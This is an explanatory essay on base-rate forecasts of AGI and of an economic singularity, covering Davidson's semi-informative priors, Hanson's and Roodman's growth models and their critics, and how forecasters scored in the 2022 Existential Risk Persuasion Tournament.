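363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

which leaves 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036. Someone who repeats the calculation at the end of 2026 has 70 failures and ten years to go, and gets 10/379, or 2.6%. Most of that fall comes from having fewer years left. The chance for a single year has hardly moved, from 1/364 to 1/370.

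An f of 1/300 also means a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research and a 50% chance within the first 299, or by 2255.

The formula can test the popular argument that AGI can't be close because researchers have tried and failed for so long. If f is 1/100, ignoring the failures would give a 15% chance by 2036, and counting them reduces this to 8.9%. If f is 1/1000, counting them reduces the chance only from 1.6% to 1.5%. So the record of failure is a good reason to distrust high estimates, but it gives almost no support to very low ones. According to Davidson, it can't by itself justify a figure much below 5%. Anyone who estimates 1% must have expected from the beginning that AGI would take many centuries, or must be relying on other evidence.

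The start year matters less than one might expect. With f at 1/300, a count that starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives a 4.8% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting in 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, gives 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then, gives 0.22%, but this counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to only 139 trials, and the estimate rises to 3.1%.

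### Four reference classes

Everything so far depends on f, which has to come from somewhere. Davidson takes it from four reference classes.

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. In 1927 biologists did not know that DNA carries genetic information, and by 1957 they understood how DNA, RNA and proteins are related. He discounts the list because it leaves out the fields that failed, but he still thinks AGI deserved at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which requires an f of about 1/950 or more.

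Another class is technology that transforms work and society. Davidson counts two cases in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, which at first suggests a rate of 1/5,000 a year. He then assumes that such a change is more likely in years with more technological progress. This raises the chance for a year like 1957 to between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one of the technologies that could bring about such a change, so its own chance should be lower. (Long-run economic growth offers a different base rate for such changes.)

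Other technologies that scientists are now trying to build provide a check on the method. If ten fields were each pursuing a transformative technology and each were assigned a high f, the formula would predict more breakthroughs per decade than we would expect from history. Davidson would expect fewer than half a breakthrough from ten such fields in ten years, which keeps f below about 1/100.

Finally, AGI might depend on one deep insight, like the proof of a mathematical conjecture. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of AI researchers, had studied how long notable conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year.

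| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goal of a scientific field | at least 1/1000 | at least 1% | at least 7% | most |
| Transformative technology | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | at most 33% | some |
| Other technologies in progress | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | at most 33% | little |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% | 25% | least |

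The upper limit is ten times the lower one, and Davidson used his judgment to choose 1/300 from between them. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, notes that the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference to the conclusions. The guide also mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have produced a chance of about 15%.

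A sceptic could pick other classes, and reviewers of the report proposed several, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Those would give a much lower f, although the same list included flying to the Moon, which people have done. Davidson accepts that other authors would have arrived at different numbers, but defends his choice by saying he deliberately included some classes that favour high probabilities and some that favour low ones. He also provides an online tool where readers can enter their own values.

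Some critics suspect the method would also assign a sizable probability to the Messiah arriving or someone discovering the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be very different. No serious scientific field is working on the philosopher's stone, people have failed to find it for centuries, and it may well be impossible, whereas the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist. This answers the objection, but it requires several more judgments, so avoiding silly results depends more on the forecaster's good sense than on the formula.

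A commenter in the forum discussion *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* suspects that Davidson counts the failure to build AGI twice. We know that AGI is "highly ambitious" partly because nobody has built it in 65 years, so the label already lowers f before the formula adjusts for those same 65 years. Davidson answered that the label would have been fair in 1956, since a machine that could do nearly all human work was obviously an enormous goal. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, which would make it too low. The founders of the field were certainly more hopeful than 1/300 implies.

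Because f comes from such loose analogies, it is also insensitive to the definition of AGI. It is hard to see how anyone could use the history of the atomic bomb to choose a different f for each of Metaculus's two questions.

### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of research, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960 and they had much more computing power. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation, defining each trial as an amount of effort instead of a year.

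Davidson first counts researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one researcher's work for a year. He measures percentage growth in the total so far, so going from 100 researcher-years to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This allows for diminishing returns, since later discoveries usually take more work. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson treats this as typical of a research field. If AI had grown at that rate, there would still be one trial a year. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, which means roughly two and a half trials a year.

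That makes about 160 failed trials by the end of 2020 and 40 new ones by 2036. The chance is then 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%. Having two and a half times as many trials only doubles the chance, because the extra trials before 2020 all failed.

He then counts growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. He converts this into the same units using an analysis by OpenAI, which found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a certain image-recognition result by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled in that time. So one doubling of research seemed equivalent to about five doublings of computing power, and one trial corresponds to an increase of roughly 20% in computing power.

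The largest system in 2020 was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. In Davidson's central forecast, developers will spend $1 billion on a single system by 2036, and each dollar will buy 100 times as much computation. This would multiply computing power by about 22,000, equivalent to 55 successive increases of 20%. About 220 such increases had already happened since 1956, counting from the computation a single dollar bought then. The resulting chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 is 55/(300 + 220 + 54), or just under 10%.

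Davidson's figure for computing power is higher, at 15%, mainly because he gives half the weight to calculations that start later. One assumes that AGI was impossible until developers could train a system with as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. They had passed that point only recently, so the calculation includes hardly any failures. It gives about 17%, even though it also assumes that AGI may need as much computation as the whole of evolution.

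| Trials counted in | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, AGI by 2036 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years, AGI by 2036 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power, AGI by 2036 | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined, AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| All combined, AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

For his combined central estimate, Davidson gives each way of counting a 30% weight and the possibility that AGI can't be built a 10% weight. He then shifts weight away from any calculation that would have made AGI likely by 2020, as probability theory requires.

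Because of this last step, a more optimistic value of f can lower the forecast. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise uses calendar years. With an f of 1/50, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.9%. Raising f to 1/10 lowers it to 5.9%. If AGI were that easy, somebody would probably have built it by now, so with the higher f, the failures so far raise the probability that AGI is impossible from 20% to 67%.

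The chance of AGI grows slowly after 2036, reaching only 20% by 2100, because Davidson assumes that spending on computing power stops rising then and that the number of researchers grows at the ordinary rate. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. On the same inputs, it would fall slightly further if 2026 also passed without AGI.

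### When AI changes the base rate

The class of mathematical conjectures has the best data of the four. It had an unusual test in 2026, when AI began resolving many open problems and, in September, seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

The famous result is weak evidence that the rate has changed. Six of the seven Millennium problems were still open after 2003. If each had a 1/170 chance of being solved every year, the probability of at least one solution from 2004 through 2026 was 1 − (169/170)¹³⁸, or 56%. The real probability was lower because the Millennium problems were chosen for being hard, unlike the conjectures in the AI Impacts data, but one solution in 23 years would still not have been very surprising.

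The number of ordinary problems solved is better evidence. At the old rate, about six of 1,000 notable conjectures would be solved each year. If AI and mathematicians together solved 60 in a year, luck could not explain it, and the rate would have risen tenfold to about 1/17 per year.

The new rate should not be used as f in the formula, because f is the first-trial probability, which describes how hard the problem looked before anyone began. A rate of 1/17 would describe mathematics done with the AI of 2026, which nobody had for the first seventy years. With f at 1/17, AGI would have had an 80% chance of arriving by 2020, which makes no sense as a description of AI research in the twentieth century.

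The faster rate should instead be reflected in the number of trials. A calendar year is a suitable unit only while each year's work is similar, which stops being true when AI does a growing share of the research. This matters most for AI research itself. If total research effort, including the work done by AI, keeps growing by 11% a year from the end of 2026, the researcher-year calculation gives about a 5% chance of AGI by 2036. If AI's contribution raises the growth to 30% a year, the chance is nearly 12%.

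Davidson's method can handle this only if the forecaster knows how fast effort will grow. That growth depends on how good AI becomes, which is what the forecast was meant to predict. The base rate is therefore least reliable when the technology is close. It is still useful as a baseline, because without the figure of 1/170 it would be hard to tell that anything unusual was happening in mathematics.

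### Searches with a known end

In Davidson's formula, as in Laplace's, every year without AGI lowers the chance that it arrives the following year, though under other assumptions that chance rises. The hope function that Gwern recommends comes from *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994).

In their example, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. You open the drawers one at a time and find nothing. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves the problem by adding two imaginary locked drawers to represent the 20% chance that the letter is somewhere else, which makes ten equally likely drawers. After n empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − n)/(10 − n), which falls from 80% to 67% after four drawers and 33% after seven. But the chance that it is in the very next drawer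 is 1/(10 − n), which rises from 10% to 17% and then 33%. People find it hard to accept that the first chance falls while the second rises.

The same reasoning applies if we replace the drawers with years. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within 100 years, spread evenly, so that each year has a 0.8% chance. After 50 years without AGI, 40 of the 80 percentage points have been ruled out. That leaves 40 points for the next 50 years and 20 for "never or later", so the chance of AGI within the original 100 years falls to 40/60, or 67%. The chance for the next year rises from 0.8% to 0.8/60, or 1.3%.

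| Years without AGI | Next year's chance, 80% over 100 years | Next year's chance, Laplace | Next year's chance, f = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 50% | 0.33% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.29% |
| 99 | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.25% |

The difference comes from assuming a deadline. The letter has to be in one of a fixed number of places, so each empty drawer leaves fewer places for it to be. Laplace's rule sets no limit on the number of attempts. The forecaster doesn't know how likely each attempt is to succeed, and each failure suggests that the chance is low. A forecaster who knew the chance for certain, as with a fair die, would not change it after a failure.

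The choice makes a large difference to the forecast. If the 100 years began at the end of 1956 and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 years without AGI. The evenly spread forecast then gives an 18% chance of AGI by 2036, while Davidson's formula gives 2.6%.

The deadline therefore needs a good justification, which is hard to find. After the hundredth year without AGI, the forecaster in this example would have to conclude that AGI will never arrive or will arrive at some unspecified later time. Most people would extend the deadline instead, which shows that they never really believed in it. When Irving John Good's deadline of 2000 passed, that was no reason to give up on ultraintelligent machines.

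Davidson considers one possible end-point, measured in computing power. Evolution produced human intelligence, so AGI may be very likely by the time developers can use as much computation as evolution did. Spreading 80% of the probability evenly over the tenfold increases in computation up to that point, and reserving 20% in case that much isn't enough, gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending on computing grows slowly and 29% if it grows fast. He recommends this approach over his own formula for anyone who believes in such an end-point.

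### Whether the trials are real

The assumption that AI research is a series of independent draws with the same chance of success is unrealistic, because researchers build on earlier results. In 1957 they had no realistic chance of building AGI, just as a Roman engineer could not have made a light bulb however many times he tried. Davidson agrees, but argues that the assumption makes little difference to the answer.

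As a check, Davidson builds a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. The yearly chance of AGI then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines, a much more plausible pattern. He sets the inputs so that the chance of AGI in the first 100 years stays at 25%. The chance by 2036 is 4.2% in the original version, 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. A version in which researchers must complete the steps in order also agrees with the simple formula to within a factor of two after about 50 years.

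These versions agree because none of them includes information about how many steps remain, so each leaves open the possibility that researchers are one step away. Adding that information greatly changes the result. Suppose three achievements are still missing, and researchers have worked on all of them since 1956. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, so if they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Independence is an extreme assumption, because it means that having already completed 997 other achievements would be no reason to expect the last three to be easy. But the example shows that the unrealistic trials matter much less than whether we know how far along the research is.

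### Adding what the prior leaves out

Davidson deliberately left out visible progress in AI because he wanted a starting point that did not depend on arguments about what AI systems can do. People could then adjust it for the evidence they trusted. In 2021 he thought the omission made his figures for the next few years too high, because AI was nowhere near matching people at running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. By late 2026 the evidence on research, at least, suggested the omission made them too low, because AI had solved open problems in mathematics, which his isolated person would not have known.

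Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence would have to count for. It multiplies the starting odds by a ratio:

odds of AGI by 2036 = starting odds × P(evidence given AGI by 2036) / P(evidence given no AGI by 2036)

Davidson's estimate after an uneventful 2025 is 4.6%, or odds of about 1 to 21. To reach even odds, a forecaster has to believe that AI as capable as today's would be 21 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Someone who thinks AI can become superb at mathematics and still be decades from doing most jobs might put the ratio at three, which gives about 13%. To avoid counting evidence twice, the forecaster also has to leave bigger training runs out of the ratio, because the prior already includes the growth of computing power.

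People who expect AGI within a few years have to rely on this ratio or on much faster growth in research effort, because choosing a higher f can't raise the forecast much after so many years without success. Even Laplace's rule, which assigns an absurd 50% chance to the first year, gives only a 12% chance by 2036 after 70 years of failure.

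## Economic growth history as a base rate for a singularity

Davidson took one of his base rates from the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Both revolutions also made the world economy grow much faster, and some researchers think the size and timing of those jumps indicate when to expect another. If they are right, a singularity has precedents, and a forecaster can estimate its date without looking at AI.

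### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output as three periods, or modes, in which output doubled at a steady pace. For most of that time the output figures are really population estimates, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Hanson's draft of May 2000 gives these results for the version he prefers:

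| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output | Speed relative to previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 (of brain size) | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 by 2000 | about 140 times |

There was no economy before humans, so Hanson uses the growth of the largest animal brains as a stand-in for an earlier growth mode. The entries for industry look odd because the world economy actually doubled about every 15 years. In his model, industry replaces farming very gradually, so twentieth-century growth is still a mixture of the two.

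Hanson assumes that the next mode will be faster than industry by one of the three ratios in the last column. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next mode will arrive, he assumes that industry will dominate for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. Farming lasted 7.6 doublings, and 7.6 × 6.3 years is 48 years, which takes industry from 2020 to about 2067. Using foraging instead gives 2075, and using animal brains gives 2120. If the new mode first became noticeable in 2041, output would grow more by 2047 than it had in the previous two million years.

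These estimates depend heavily on how the growth modes combine. Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves, which fits almost as well (an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7%). With this model, the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. His first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a range of one month to four years.

Hanson tested the preferred version by fitting it only to data up to 1900. It gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the start of industry's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his dates are less reliable than his growth rates. But growth has since been slower than the preferred version predicts. That version gives farming and industry equal weight in 2020, so world output should have been growing at just under 6% a year, but it grew by about 3.6% a year in the 2010s.

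### Reaching infinity in finite time

Other researchers drop the separate modes and assume that growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is the size of the economy, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If B is 1, the economy's percentage growth rate doubles whenever its size doubles. Suppose such an economy needs 100 years to double. The next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take only 200 years in total, so the economy becomes infinite on a definite date. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. It happens for any B above 0, because each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the previous one.

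In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, which it predicted would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the day as a joke, but the curve fitted the previous two thousand years well. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

### Roodman's 2047

Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) applies the equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Roodman did the work for Open Philanthropy, which also published Davidson's report. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means each doubling of output takes 68% as long as the last.

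The date follows from the size of the economy in 2019, about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars. At that size, the fitted equation gives a growth rate of 7.1% a year. The time left until the economy becomes infinite is 1 divided by B times the growth rate, or 1/(0.55 × 0.071), which is about 26 years and would put the date at 2045.

Roodman's model also has a random term, which represents plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Random swings slow growth a little, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves an economy 1% smaller, and this moves the median date to 2047. They also spread out the possible dates. With Roodman's published parameters, the economy becomes infinite between about 2039 and 2059 in nine in ten simulated futures. The median has a margin of error of 16 years either way, because the data don't determine the parameters exactly.

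When Roodman starts the simulation in 10,000 BC, randomness matters much more. One of twenty simulated histories in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his plain-language account, takes off by 3000 BC, while others still haven't by AD 5000. The median takeoff date is 1527. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but when the simulation starts in 2019, the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

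Roodman interprets the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops working before output reaches that point, perhaps after growth far beyond anything seen so far.

### The fit since 1950

The fitted equation does badly in the period with the best data. Both columns of this table come from Roodman's published figures. The first shows the growth rate the equation gives for the economy's size at the start of the decade, and the second shows output's actual growth rate.

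| Decade | Equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960s | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970s | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 1980s | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990s | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 2000s | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 2010s (to 2019) | 6.2% | 3.6% |

Scott Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) calls 1960 the year "the singularity was cancelled". Until then, the time the world economy took to double had been shrinking almost in a straight line, on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century. If that trend had continued, growth would have nearly quadrupled, but it fell.

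Slow growth also keeps pushing the projected singularity later. When Roodman stops his data in 2000, the median date is 2031. Adding the data through 2019 moves it to 2047. If B stays at 0.55 but the projection starts from 2019's 3% growth, the time until output becomes infinite is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or 61 years, which moves the date to 2080.

The years since 2019 are not strong evidence against the model on their own. On its median path, output rises by about two thirds between 2019 and 2026, while growth of 3% a year would raise it by only 23%. But the model's random term is large enough that roughly one in six simulated futures grow no faster than that. The bigger problem is that the model's errors form long runs, which should not happen if history were a smooth acceleration plus random noise. When Roodman fits the model only to earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is above the 90th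 percentile of what the model predicts, and all four values since 1990 are low.

A forecaster who uses this history as evidence for a coming singularity has to make three disputed assumptions: that the old data are good enough to show an acceleration, that the past speed-ups had a common cause, and that this cause can operate again.

### How good the ancient data are

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for a long-run hyperbolic growth trend. The economist Michael Kremer had made the classic case for one in 1993, but Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

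Errors in historical population estimates can remove the apparent acceleration in growth. In Roodman's series, world population grows from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 168 million in AD 1 and 438 million in 1500, so the annual growth rate rises from 0.037% before AD 1 to 0.064% afterwards. If the AD 1 population were 50% higher, at 252 million, the growth rate would instead fall slightly, from 0.041% to 0.037%.

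Roodman tested how much errors in the old data would matter. When he cut the earliest output figures by almost two thirds, and later ones by less, the median date for the singularity moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way moved it to 2043. This shows that the date depends mostly on modern data. But each test shifted all the figures in the same direction, so he did not test for separate errors in individual figures, which could create or hide an acceleration between two dates.

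The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, largely accepted the criticism of the figures for AD 1 to 1500 but did not think it strengthened the case against a smooth acceleration much. He argued that growth was clearly faster after 1500 than before, and that discarding the bad data also removes some of the evidence for that case, such as the slow growth of the Middle Ages.

### One acceleration or a few jumps

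People who argue for a common cause usually point to ideas. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but everyone can use the idea of a plough at once. Roodman illustrates the effect with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units.

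The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input triples from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold to 36. A generation later, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764. Growth accelerates because a richer economy can pay for more ideas, and each idea makes all the other inputs more productive.

Garfinkel thinks this story exaggerates the role of innovation before modern times, and that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well. If that transition had causes specific to it, we can infer little from it about whether another is coming.

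Christiano objected that a series of separate exponentials needs many more parameters than a smooth acceleration and still fits the period after 1500 very badly. Hanson's preferred version has eight parameters, compared with four in Roodman's model. A model with more parameters can fit a wider range of data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Garfinkel answered that his view did not depend on clean exponentials. He thought it more likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough upper limit that the next era raised.

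Replying to the post, Roodman argued that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel mostly asked whether growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. Any B above 0 leads to infinity, and Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55. But Roodman accepted that growth may accelerate in jumps, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

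He also pointed out that replacing a smooth curve with Hanson's modes doesn't remove the singularity. If output doubled every two weeks and the new mode lasted eight doublings, it would end in about four months. A further mode 150 times as fast would double output about every two hours and last less than a day. The modes keep getting shorter, and their total length is finite, as with hyperbolic growth.

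### Whether the loop can restart

For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Growth in output per person stayed at about 1.7% a year instead of speeding up.

AI could close the loop again if money could buy more workers in the form of machines. Davidson makes this case in another report from 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which doubles the economy in under three years. A standard formula for output shows why AI might cause it:

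Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

In the Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = AK^α L^(1−α), Y is output, A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. With α at 0.3, a typical value, doubling the capital raises output by only 23%, because there are no extra people to use it. If AI can do all the work, capital supplies the labour too, and α rises to 1. Doubling the capital then doubles output, which pays for more capital, and any improvement in technology makes growth accelerate.

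The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises Davidson, as well as Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's review of the arguments for explosive growth. It objects that the result is highly sensitive to the value of α. If α is even slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth eventually settles down, but if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity.

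This objection is good against forecasts of infinite output but weak against forecasts of a few decades of very fast growth. Suppose α is 0.95. After capital has grown a thousandfold, each unit of it still produces 71% as much as at the start, so growth slows by less than a third. The assumption that AI can do all the work is more doubtful. If some necessary tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output.

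Physical limits also raise the question of when growth would stop. When Roodman adds depletable natural resources to his model, the simulated economy explodes and then collapses. In a recent discussion paper, the economist Wim Naudé puts a thermodynamic limit less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after the invention of an artificial superintelligence. But 26 years of growth that ended at that limit would still count as a singularity under most definitions.

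A restarted loop should be visible before it dominates the economy. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, bringing world growth to about 8%. Nothing like that had happened as of 2026.

### What two transitions can show

Hanson's three speed ratios are remarkably similar, but one compares an economy with animal brains. That leaves two transitions, and in both an era ended with a change to much faster growth. Laplace's rule, applied to two successes in two trials, gives a 3/4 chance that the industrial era will end the same way. This estimate doesn't cover when that would happen, and it leaves out the possibility that the industrial era continues, because it counts only eras that ended.

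To estimate when the next transition will come, a forecaster has to choose a unit of time, and the choice greatly changes the estimate. Davidson counts two transitions in 10,000 years, which gives about a 1.5% chance of another by 2100. Two transitions over Hanson's two million years give less than 0.01%. Measured in doublings of world output, there have been two transitions in about 27 doublings. At 3% growth, the economy will double about three more times by 2100, which gives a chance of about 22%. Doublings seem the better unit, since a bigger economy has more people and resources with which to discover a new way to grow, but this reasoning already assumes part of the theory in dispute.

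The choice of period explains how people can cite the same history for opposite forecasts:

| Period | What growth did | Forecast if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| Two million years | Jumped twice | Doubling every few weeks, from about 2070 |
| 12,000 years | Rose with the size of the economy | Infinite output around 2047 |
| 200 years, United States | Stayed near 1.7% a year per person | More of the same |
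| Since the 1960s | Fell from about 5% to 3.6% a year | Slower growth |

Economists who expect world growth of 2% to 3% mostly rely on the last two rows. They add that population growth is slowing and that countries such as China will grow more slowly once they catch up with the richest. A commenter on the forum post *Hyperbolic growth* argues that growth has probably already peaked. The world economy has doubled three times since 1965 but still grows more slowly than it did then, which the commenter believes had never happened before.

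Shorter periods have far better data but contain no transitions to faster growth, so a forecaster in 1700 who relied on the previous two centuries would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Longer periods do contain transitions, but their data are poor and most of their years come from economies of foragers and farmers. Whether to expect AI to make growth accelerate again also depends on why the acceleration stopped. If it stopped because people had fewer children, there is reason to expect AI to restart it. There is much less reason if ideas became too hard to find, unless AI can also find them faster than they become harder to find.

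## How base-rate forecasters scored: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters who start from base rates have also answered AI questions that came due within a few years, so we can check those answers, though nobody can yet check a date for the singularity. Many of these forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

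Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions with short deadlines. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues first gave the name to the most accurate 2% of entrants in a contest funded by a US intelligence research agency. Superforecasters tend to begin with the outside view, though the 2022 tournament did not require it. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

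### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, the organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated the questions again and could revise their answers. There were 59 main questions. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions due to be resolved in 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded persuasive written arguments. For more distant events they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. This lets the organisers pay prizes decades before the outcomes are known, but it measures agreement with other forecasters rather than accuracy.

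The AI questions covered test scores, the cost of training large models, and AGI. Rose Hadshar, who analysed the AGI forecasts with the institute, reports two versions of the AGI question. One asked when a single system would pass four tests much like those on Metaculus, including a two-hour Turing test and Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The other asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. AI specialists gave 9% and 46%, but only five answered.

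Shortly afterwards the institute asked participants about AGI again, this time defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world just as much. The superforecasters' median was 13% by 2070, lower than their figure for Bostrom's agreement even though the deadline is 20 years later. The stricter definition may not explain the whole difference, because more people answered the second survey and it offered no prizes.

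### Too low on AI, too high on climate technology

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 individual questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
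| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That was enough for a gold medal. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold was about 2035, roughly ten years too late, and the experts' was about 2030, roughly five years too late.

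The more closely the four events are linked, the less bad these results are. If the events were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to 1 in 500. If a single development decided all four, the chance of getting them all would be the smallest figure in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The truth is probably closer to the second case, because better language models raise all four scores at once. That makes the table look more like one bad miss than four. The results favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 65 in the first case and 4 in the second.

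In climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. In all six cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, so they were less accurate than the experts where technology moved quickly and more accurate where it hardly moved.

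Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen, which favors both rules. The no-change rule would have done much worse in a tournament about AI alone.

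The scores are also little help in deciding whom to trust about the distant future. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero.

### Why the AI forecasts were too low

Hadshar quotes the teams' written reasoning about AGI, AI catastrophes and computing power, not about the olympiad or the benchmarks. The quotes therefore show how participants thought about AI in general but cannot prove what led to the 2.3% forecast.

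Base rates played a part in the forecasts. One team described a split between members who extended recent trends and members who took "the long view", noting that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and had produced many over-optimistic predictions. Another team argued that forecasts by AI experts and enthusiasts had been so optimistic that people should be skeptical of them.

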